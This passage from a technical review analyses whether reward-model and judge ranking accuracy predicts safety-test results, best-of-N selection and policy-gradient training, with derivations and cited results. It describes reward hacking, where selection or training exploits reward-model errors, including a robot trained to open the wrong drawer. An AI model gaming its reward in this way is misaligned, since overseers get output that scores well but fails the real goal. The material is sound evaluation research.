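Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, found a similar pattern among judge models that rated 3,000 chatbot messages in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Alpha among the three judges was 0.77 for how well a message handled a crisis, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 30.8% of the relevant messages as failures and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged only 9.7%. Gemini's ratings were also 1.89 points higher than a psychologist's on a scale from 0 to 5. The psychologist was the only human rater and had helped to design the test, and the researchers were developing a judge of their own. The judges did better on the simpler question of whether a message involved a crisis at all, where alpha was 0.80 and their errors were mostly false alarms.

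In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small judge model agreed with the author's safety-risk labels on 72% of 54 answers but matched none of the 11 labels that marked a risk. Labeling every answer "no risk" would have produced 80% agreement.

Errors can cluster on the riskiest items even when agreement looks consistent across risk levels. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, a language model classified whether chatbots had answered questions about suicide directly. Its labels matched human ones on 96.3% of 300 answers, and the study describes agreement as consistent across five levels of risk. From lowest to highest risk, agreement was 98.3%, 100%, 98.3%, 90% and 95%. With 60 answers per level, nine of the 11 errors fall in the two riskiest levels. This is probably because the chatbots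 answered almost all the low-risk questions directly, which left little for the classifier to get wrong.

### Evidence of the opposite pattern

Moderation models, which developers train to detect harmful text, mostly miss mild harm. *BingoGuard* (2025) tested several of them on 988 harmful answers that people had sorted into four levels of severity. The table shows the share of answers at each level that each of four models detected.

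| Model | Level 1 (mildest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (most severe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard2 | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

Many of the misses at level 1 may not be mistakes, since those answers could be acceptable under other safety policies. Detection was far better at levels 3 and 4, although LlamaGuard2 missed a third of the most severe answers. Three of the older models did slightly worse at level 4 than at level 3. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to severity. *BingoGuard* took 279 prompts with several answers each and ranked the answers to each prompt by severity and by the model's probability that they were unsafe. The two rankings differed for 56 to 80 prompts, depending on the model.

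Some medical studies also find that models do well on serious cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models reached an accuracy of 89%. They generally recognised emergencies and more often confused routine appointments with observation at home. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, concludes that chatbots did adequately at the extremes of risk and failed in between. But in two of the studies it cites, the chatbots underrated the most serious cases.

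Errors can also spread across the whole scale. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, had three 2024 models rate 48 possible replies to suicidal patients from −3 (highly inappropriate) to 3 (highly appropriate). The models' ratings correlated with those of suicide experts at 0.81 to 0.96, but the models rated 75% to 83% of the replies higher than the experts did. The average difference was 0.61 to 0.86 points. Because the error is mainly an upward shift in the ratings, moving the cut-off could correct much of it.

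The most relevant evidence on moral judgments is about disagreement among people more than the severity of the act. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 1,618 everyday dilemmas from an online forum to compare the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that found it acceptable. The two shares were close when nearly everyone agreed, but differed by about 0.34 for GPT models when people were almost evenly split. If people agree most about the worst acts, models should match human judgments most closely on those acts.

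But the measure itself produces part of this pattern. A model that always gives the majority's verdict will differ from people by 0.05 when 95% of them agree and by 0.5 when they are evenly split. The dilemmas were also ordinary personal conflicts, so we can't learn much from them about how models judge extreme harm.

The studies disagree partly because they use different severe cases. Blatant harms and textbook emergencies are easy to recognise, while a worsening asthma attack or a harmful chain of ordinary-looking actions is harder. None of the studies measures how often severe errors occur in everyday use. Xiao and colleagues deliberately made a third of their questions high-risk, and say this mix doesn't reflect what patients ask. If emergencies are rarer among real questions, the same rate of missed emergencies would lower an overall coefficient even less.

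## What happens when the ranking is used to pick the best of many answers?

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Increasing N makes it more likely that at least one answer is excellent, but also that a bad answer gets a very high score, in which case best-of-N returns it.

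A reward model could order all possible answers to a prompt perfectly, except that it puts the worst 1% on top. Its pairwise accuracy would be 98% and its tau 0.96, the same as for the model that ranked the ten severe answers out of 1,000 as the least harmful. Best-of-N would return one of the worst 1% whenever the N answers include at least one of them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

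The table also gives the average quality of the returned answer, on a scale where the worst possible answer is 0, the best is 1 and the rest are evenly spaced between them.

| N | Chance of returning one of the worst 1% | Average quality | Average quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 9% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
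| 64 | 47% | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Average quality peaks at N = 9. At N = 64, best-of-N is hardly better than returning a random answer, and at N = 256 it is far worse. Researchers call this kind of decline reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

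### Which part of the ranking counts

A short formula gives the average quality of the chosen answer for any number of answers N. *Whether or Where* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this formula and credits the set-up to Khalaf and colleagues.

Replace each score with its position u in the ranking of all possible answers to the prompt, so that u = 0.99 means a higher score than 99% of them. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the answers at position u. All N answers fall below u with probability u^N, so the position of the winner has the density N·u^(N−1), the derivative of u^N. Averaging Q over the winner's possible positions gives the expected quality of the returned answer:

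V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

For the perfect reward model above, Q(u) = u, so V(N) = N/(N + 1). For the flawed model, Q(u) is u + 0.01 up to the 99th percentile and u − 0.99 above that, so V(N) = 0.99^N + 0.01 − 1/(N + 1).

The identity assumes independent draws and no tied scores. It uses only ranks, so the differences in scale that can ruin a fixed cut-off don't affect it. But it gives the top ranks much more weight as N grows. At N = 1 every position has the same weight, while at N = 64 the top 1% has 47% of the total.

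Pairwise accuracy corresponds to N = 2. Suppose a share p of the answers is correct, the rest are wrong, and the reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one with probability A. The best of two answers is correct if both are, or if only one is and the reward model picks it:

V(2) = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

V(2) − V(1) = p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

The factor 2A − 1 is tau, computed on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Tau therefore determines exactly how much a second answer helps, but not how much a 64th one does. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) draw the same contrast in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. In their analysis, pairwise accuracy determines whether results improve at first, and the highest scores of correct and wrong answers determine what happens at large N.

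Gui and colleagues also derive the gain from one more answer:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra answer changes the result only if it beats the current winner. The term u^N(1 − u) is the probability that the current winner ranks below position u and the new answer ranks above it. This probability is largest at u = N/(N + 1). Extra answers can make the result worse on average only if Q falls somewhere as u rises, meaning that some higher-scoring answers are actually worse.

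Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can't change direction more often than Q does. Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim that is not true in general, that V(N) has at most one peak or trough for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose the only good answers are those ranked between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.001%. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 40% of the time at N = 1, 59% at N = 4, 0.1% at N = 100 and nearly always at N = 1,000,000, so V(N) has both a peak and a trough. Their result holds when Q has a single peak, which may be the usual case.

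### Defects too small to notice

Suppose two reward models have the same Q except in the top share δ of the ranking. Their results can differ only if the winner comes from that top share, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N. If quality runs from 0 to 1, Gui and colleagues therefore have the bound

difference in V(N) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^N ≤ Nδ

A defect in the top 0.1% of the ranking can change average quality by at most 0.016 when picking the best of N = 16 answers, but by up to 0.63 at N = 1,000. As a rule of thumb, a defect in the top fraction δ has little effect on average quality until N approaches 1/δ.

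So testing best-of-N up to some N can't rule out a decline at a larger N. A developer who plans to draw 256 answers should test with at least 256. The bound also implies that a defect in the top 0.1% of answers has little effect on average quality when a developer draws only four. But if the answers in that top share are dangerous, even a small chance of returning one may be too high.

### Why the shape of the errors matters

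Whether Q falls at the top depends on the reward model's errors. Gui and colleagues first assume that a score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality has an upper limit. A very high score can then come from a good answer or a large error.

Suppose half the answers are correct, with a quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a quality of 0. A correct answer gets a score of s when its error is s − 1, and a wrong one when its error is s. If p is the probability density of the errors, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are p(s − 1)/p(s). The table gives the resulting probabilities for three kinds of error.

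| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.4% | 73.1% | 74.6% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73.1% | 68.5% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73.1% | 60.1% |
| Limit | 100% | 73.1% | 50% |

Gaussian errors follow the normal bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. Each extra unit of error reduces their density by a larger factor than the last, so the extra unit that a wrong answer needs becomes less and less likely, and best-of-N keeps improving. With Laplace errors (here with a scale of 1), each extra unit reduces the density by the same factor, so the odds stop changing and best-of-N reaches a plateau.

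The heavy-tailed errors in the last column follow Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Far out in the tail, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as one of 99, so an extreme score gives almost no information about the answer. Best-of-N improves up to N = 11, by Gui and colleagues' calculation, and then gradually falls back to the 50% of a random choice.

A high correlation doesn't prevent true quality from declining as N grows. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with somewhat heavier tails, raising the correlation between scores and true quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best N only from 12 to 32, though it made the later decline smaller. With t-distributed errors that had much lighter tails (30 degrees of freedom), true quality did not decline up to N = 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually will.

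Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already proved a result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They considered items whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, the average true value of these items falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises, so stricter selection ends up no better than no selection. But if the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

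Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They used one called Starling-7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. This suggests that the errors have light tails too. Reward hacking is still possible, because the errors may depend on how good an answer is, and Kwa and colleagues think this dependence is likely.

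### When bad answers have the largest errors

Even Gaussian errors can make best-of-N fail if they vary more on bad answers than on good ones. Gui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the quality of the returned answer approaches the quality level where errors vary most. If that is the lowest level, best-of-N ends up returning the worst answers. In their simulations of this case, results with a reward model of 83% pairwise accuracy peaked at N = 32 and then declined. When the errors varied most on the best answers, results kept improving up to N = 512.

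Yano and colleagues give a formula for correct and wrong answers whose scores both follow bell curves. Correct answers have the higher mean, μc against μw, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σw against σc. The highest score among the wrong answers catches up with the highest among the correct ones at roughly

N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

Suppose correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0. Raising the wrong answers' standard deviation from 1.2 to 1.5 lowers pairwise accuracy from 74% to 71%, but it lowers N* from about 270,000 to about 7. The formula overstates how quickly top scores grow, so with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers the true crossing points come later. Still, two reward models only three points apart in accuracy can have safe ranges of N that differ by a factor of thousands.

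Yes-or-no graders have a similar asymmetry. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, study best-of-N with a grader that only approves or rejects. Let p be the share of correct answers and α the share of wrong answers that the grader approves. If the grader approves every correct answer, the chance of returning a correct one can't exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

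however large N is. If the grader instead rejects some correct answers but never approves a wrong one, the chance still approaches 100%, only more slowly.

Two graders judge answers, half of which are correct. Grader A approves all the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Grader B approves 80% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. Each labels 90% of answers correctly. Each puts 80% of correct–wrong pairs in the right order and ties the other 20%, so their pairwise accuracy is the same however ties are scored. At N = 16, best-of-N returns a correct answer 83% of the time with grader A and more than 99.9% of the time with grader B. Grader A's errors are all approvals of wrong answers, which are critical misses in a safety test.

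Real graders can be closer to A. Agrawal and colleagues compare process reward models, which grade each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. One of them, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of wrong ones. Another, GenPRM-7B, rejected 74% of wrong steps but accepted only 52% of correct ones.

### Where real reward models fail

Gui and colleagues test for defects at the top of the ranking with a measure they call tail excess, which is the average quality of the highest-scoring answers minus the average quality of all answers. If it is negative, the highest-scoring answers are worse on average than randomly chosen ones.

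They computed it for 13 reward models on five public task sets, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. Each prompt had 32 answers with known correctness, and the top group was the four highest-scoring answers. The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 pairings of reward model and task set, all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 (percentage points) |
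|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 16.5 |

Anyone who checked pairwise accuracy on programming problems would have seen these failures, because four of the six reward models ordered correct and wrong programs worse than chance and the other two did barely better. The opening example shows that a reward model can be 98% accurate overall and still do terribly at the top of the ranking, but none of these six models is such a case.

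Averaging over all five tasks could still hide the problem, and so could testing on answers from a model other than the one whose answers will be ranked. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The wrong programs with top scores tended to look polished, as they were typically about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to define the required function.

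To Kwa and colleagues, the reward model Starling-7B's scores on chat answers looked reassuringly normal. But the model did about as badly as any on code, so you can tell little about selection on one kind of text from a well-behaved distribution of scores on another.

Gui and colleagues found no comparable failure in mathematics under normal conditions. Four reward models scored 256 answers to each of 1,819 problems from two sets. Their pairwise accuracies ranged from 71% to 81%, and none showed a statistically clear decline in performance up to N = 256. The one clear failure occurred when a reward model called Tulu was given the answers without the questions. Its pairwise accuracy fell to 58%, and its performance peaked at N = 4 and dropped six percentage points by N = 256. The decline was no longer clear when a placeholder replaced the question, so the missing question wasn't the only cause.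 Presenting the answer as if a user had written it may have distorted the model's scores.

### How well ordinary accuracy predicts selection

Best-of-N depends on the top of the ranking. Ordinary accuracy may still predict its results, because the evidence mostly suggests that reward models that do well overall also tend to do well at the top.

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test, with 113 reward models of widely varying quality. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. For each reward model, they calculated how well the language model would have done if it had always given the top-scoring answer. These results, averaged over the benchmarks, had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. (The link with results from reinforcement learning was weaker.)

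Some parts of the benchmark predicted best-of-N results better than others. The factuality part had the highest correlation with those results, and the mathematics part predicted results in mathematics and coding particularly well. The part on staying on topic was less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven benchmarks tested that skill.

This is strong evidence in favour of accuracy for choosing among reward models at a moderate N, but weaker evidence about rare defects. At N = 16, a defect in the top 1% can change average quality by at most 15% of its range, so a badly affected reward model might not stand out among 113 that differ greatly in other ways. A correlation at a single N also can't show whether any of the reward models would have done better with fewer answers.

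RewardBench 2 is also closer to best-of-N than an ordinary test on pairs is. On five of its six parts, a reward model gets credit only if it scores the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% on pairs.

Gui and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure directly, and the result is awkward for their own proposal. They split the prompts for each of the 65 pairings in half. If tail excess was negative on one half, they chose the best limit on N from that half and tested it on the other. Otherwise they kept N at 32. They then checked which measure best predicted where such a limit would clearly help, which it did in nine of 130 cases.

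They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random case where the limit helped as riskier than a random case where it didn't. Tail excess had an AUC of 0.983 and ordinary pairwise accuracy had 0.972, a difference well within the margin of error. With only nine positive cases, the experiment couldn't have detected a modest advantage for either. Gui and colleagues accept that tail excess should complement accuracy, not replace it. Unlike accuracy, it also indicates which values of N are at risk.

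Judge models seem to have more trouble picking the best of several answers than comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges that evaluate AI research agents, reports that accuracy fell when judges had to pick the one sound piece of work from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives. Some of this fall is expected, because the judge has to get more comparisons right. A judge that is right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors, would rank the sound piece above all five alternatives only 59% of the time. Accuracy on pairs therefore overstates how often judges will find the best item, though the fall doesn't prove that they are worse at the top of a ranking than elsewhere.

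### Choosing N

Developers can avoid much of the damage by drawing fewer answers. On the six failing pairings, Gui and colleagues raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points on average by limiting the number of answers instead of using all 32. Picking at random while favouring high-scoring answers raised it by the same amount. Over all 65 pairings, the limit raised correctness by less than one point, because most of the reward models had no problem to fix.

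Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after reversing the relation between score and true quality among the highest-scoring answers. Even when they reversed it only in the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached roughly 50.

All these methods need some answers of known quality, and several researchers have tried to remove that requirement. Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores, assume that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers, and stop sampling before wrong answers are expected to dominate the top scores. This would fail where wrong answers score higher on average, as they probably did for several of the reward models that failed on code.

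*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule to the distribution of scores for each prompt. It behaves like best-of-N when few answers score near the maximum and becomes more cautious when many do. It did better than fixed rules in the paper's tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But the scores alone don't show whether the top-scoring answers are good. In Gui and colleagues' comparison, a different measure of the spread of the top scores had an AUC of only 0.355, which is worse than guessing.

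Sriraman and Block give the best theoretical defence of ordinary best-of-N. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the returned answer is better than a random one from the same language model. They prove that best-of-N achieves an optimal win rate if the reward model's pairwise error is small and N is well chosen. They also prove that a small pairwise error can't guarantee a high average reward, and that best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking when N is too large.

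In the opening example, average quality is the same as win rate, because an answer of quality 0.82 beats 82% of all answers. Win rate is highest at N = 9, where it rises from 50% to 82%, but the chance of returning one of the worst answers also rises, from 1% to 8.6%. If those answers are only useless, the higher win rate is worth the added risk. If returning one does 100 units of harm on the same scale as quality, expected harm rises from 1 to 8.6 units while average quality rises by only 0.32, and it would be better to draw a single answer without using the reward model.

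## Does ranking accuracy predict what a model learns in training?

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, but developers also use reward models to train language models. In policy gradient training, the usual method, the language model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the current average more likely and the others less likely.

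In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified case with one prompt and a fixed set of possible answers. Each answer has a logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the answer's probability. If learning about one answer says nothing about the others, then

rate of change of y's logit = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the current probability of answer y, r(y) is its score, and V is the average score of the language model's answers. An answer's logit grows quickly only if the answer is likely and scores above average.

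One of their simulations has five answers: the best, a mediocre one and three bad ones. The table shows how fast each logit changes at the start of training, first with the true scores and then with a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer as bad.

| Answer | Probability | True score | Rate of change | Wrong score | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
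| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true scores, V is 0 and the mediocre answer's logit grows eight times as fast as the best answer's. The best answer even becomes less likely at first, because probabilities must add up to 1. In the simulation, the language model came to give the mediocre answer almost every time and kept doing so for a long while. With the wrong scores, V is −0.9 and only the best answer is above average. The language model learned that answer directly, even though this reward model was less accurate.

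### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

From this analysis, Shang and colleagues derive five types of error.

| Effect on training | The reward model's error |
|---|---|
| Harmful | It scores a bad answer above the best one. |
| Harmful | It gives a bad answer a middling score, above average but below the best, and that answer is likelier than the best one. |
| Benign | It gives an answer other than the best a wrong score that is still below the starting average. |
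| Benign | It misjudges an answer that the language model is very unlikely to write. |
| Beneficial | It gives a low score to a mediocre answer that is likelier than the best one. |

"Harmful" here means harmful to training, regardless of the error's severity. If a reward model gives a high score to instructions for poisoning someone, but the language model almost never writes such instructions, the error counts as benign even though it is a critical miss.

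The classes also depend on how similar the answers are. Training a real language model to give one answer also makes similar answers more likely. If the mediocre answer closely resembles the best one, rewarding it can help the model learn the best one, so scoring it low may be a mistake after all.

Shang and colleagues found the same kind of stall when they trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They added two instructions to each prompt, one much easier than the other, such as to start with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When the model earned half a point for following each instruction, it learned only the easier one. When it earned a point only for following both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

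### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, which forgives a wrong order if the rejected answer scores below the language model's average:

harm-aware accuracy = share of pairs in which r(rejected) < max(r(chosen), V)

They estimate V for each prompt from ten answers that the language model writes before training.

The same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each language model. This metric counts a pair as correct if the rejected answer scores below either the chosen answer or the average of the language model's own answers. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, which ordinary accuracy counts as an error. If the language model's answers average 0.9, the pair counts as correct, because both answers score below that average and training will make neither more likely. If a weaker language model's answers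 average 0.1, the pair counts as an error, because 0.5 is above both 0.2 and 0.1.

Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient. If the chosen answer in the first case was excellent, training will discourage it, and the measure won't reflect the loss.

### Thirteen reward models, four language models

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using about 9,800 prompts. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the truth. It decided which answer in each pair was better and measured how much the language models improved. The published averages give these Spearman correlations with the improvement:

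| Language model | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicted the improvement better than ranking accuracy did for the two Llama models and made little or no difference for the others. All the correlations are below 0.4 before rounding, and with 13 reward models a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant. The two measures are nearly the same for Qwen because its own answers scored so low before training that rejected answers rarely scored below the average of Qwen's answers.

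Developers mostly want to know which reward model to choose. Choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy gave 74% of the best available improvement for the larger Llama and 82% for the smaller one. Choosing by harm-aware accuracy led to the best reward model for both Llamas, but to a slightly worse one for OLMo than choosing by ordinary accuracy.

The reward model InternLM2-1.8B ordered 82.8% of the pairs correctly. When used for training, it improved OLMo the most of the 13 reward models and the larger Llama the least, and it made the other two language models much worse. A GPT-4 judge preferred the smaller Llama's answers after this training to its original ones only 0.9% of the time. Ordinary accuracy can't predict these differences because it is the same for all four language models.

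The weak correlations also depend on which model is used as the ground truth. When Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama with a Skywork reward model instead of ArmoRM, the correlation with improvement was 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for the harm-aware version. Five of the 13 reward models belonged to the same Skywork family, which probably explains part of the increase. Among the other eight, ordinary accuracy still correlated with improvement at about 0.5, so it has some value for predicting the results of training.

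Other studies disagree in the same way. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), compared ten reward models that differed only in how many training labels the researchers had flipped at random. Accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with results in training and 0.75 with results in best-of-N sampling. Random flips probably give the reward models similar kinds of errors, so accuracy measures how many errors they make. Reward models from different developers may also differ in the kinds of errors they make. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between its own ranking of reward models and their results in training. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones did.

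### Errors among the best answers

Accuracy may also predict poorly because it gives the same weight to errors on good and bad answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate which errors cost the most. They assume that training reaches its theoretical optimum, with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the win rate against the original language model is

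win rate = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Q(u) is the true quality of answers at position u in the reward model's ranking, as in the best-of-N formula. Only the weights differ, and they also shift towards the top of the ranking as β falls, which makes training more aggressive.

Suppose one reward model reverses the order of the worse half of all answers, and another reverses the better half. Each misorders a quarter of all pairs, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 75% and a tau of 0.5. The formula gives these win rates:

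| β | Perfect reward model | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks to produce a score. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, then revised them after comparing pairs of answers from either good or great models. The table shows how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences on strong and weak answers, with ties counted as errors. The last column shows the win rate of a language model trained with the rubrics against a stronger version of itself on one set of general prompts.

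| Pairs used to revise the rubrics | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% |

The rows with a single pair are the best evidence for the theory. The good pair improved accuracy on weak answers more, but the great pair led to the better language model, and the same happened with medical and financial prompts. The last two rows don't fit as well, since the rubrics with lower accuracy on strong answers did slightly better in training. GPT-4.1 also judged the final answers, so people might have ranked the results differently. Wen and colleagues provide some independent support. They found that accuracy predicted training results best on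 pairs of a high-ranked and a middling answer.

This is compatible with Shang and colleagues' finding that errors on unlikely answers are benign, even though the best answers are often unlikely before training, because the two analyses cover different stages. Shang and colleagues' proof holds for a fixed amount of training, and the longer training runs, the rarer an answer must be for an error on it to be negligible. The formula in *Chasing the Tail* describes the end point of training, when top-scoring answers that were once rare may have become common. Both analyses imply that errors among low-scoring answers matter little.

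### Scores that are too close together

Suppose a language model writes two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and −1, and another scores them 0.01 and −0.01. Both have perfect ranking accuracy, but at the start of training the logits change at a rate of 0.5 with the first and 0.005 with the second, so the language model initially learns 100 times more slowly with the second.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this property by reward variance:

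reward variance = average of (r(y) − V)² over the language model's own answers

The variance is 1 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), however accurate the reward model is. Putting all reward models on a common scale doesn't always solve this problem, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to answers the language model never writes and nearly equal scores to the answers it does write.

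In an experiment with six reward models, variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the training prompts. Accuracy on the language model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence, because the researchers made one of the six reward models by squeezing the true scores together, which gave it perfect accuracy and very low variance. Among the other five, models with higher accuracy on the language model's own answers also had higher variance, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Razin and colleagues also warn that accuracy matters more in longer training, when reward hacking can set in.

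High variance at the start doesn't guarantee fast learning either. In the example with five answers, the variance starts at 0.82 with the true scores and 0.19 with the wrong ones, yet the language model reaches the best answer sooner with the wrong scores. Shang and colleagues explain that the variance under the true scores collapses later, once the language model gives the mediocre answer nearly every time.

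### Matching the reward model to the language model

Razin and colleagues also prove that training with the same reward model can be fast for one language model and arbitrarily slow for another. Malik and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice when they trained one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. Among reward models that suited it, all those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave similarly good results. Results were much worse when the reward model was built from a different line of models than Tulu or trained on different prompts. Some of the benchmark's top scorers barely helped. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a top-scoring reward model rather than using the model itself.

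Lineage explains the results of Shang and colleagues less well. Of the 13 reward models, one built on Llama 3.2 was the best for both Llama models, as expected, but it was also the best for Qwen. The four reward models built on Qwen3 came second, sixth, seventh and eighth for Qwen. InternLM2 was the best for OLMo, though the two share no lineage. The two studies used different training algorithms, which may account for some of the disagreement.

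A more direct check is to see how a reward model scores what the model in training already does. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CriticHack* with a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Robometer, a reward model that judges attempts from camera images, scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time. The overall figure hid this problem because most failures made little progress, and Robometer scored successes above those about 91% of the time.

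Wrong-drawer attempts scored well above the robot's average, so policy gradient training should make them more common. Training with Robometer raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training with actual success as the reward raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a cube that stood near a decoy. Luo and colleagues predicted before training which of three arrangements would teach the robot to stack the decoy. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and didn't increase in the other two.

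## Do coefficients weighted toward the top solve the problem?

Tau, rho and pairwise accuracy give Models A and B identical scores because they treat an error at the top of the list the same as one at the bottom. Researchers who evaluate search engines met this problem early, since people rarely read past the first results, and several designed coefficients that penalize errors near the top more heavily. All the coefficients of this kind below score Model B higher than Model A, but the margin varies widely, and some still give excellent scores to a model that ranks every severe answer last.

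### Five ways to weight the top

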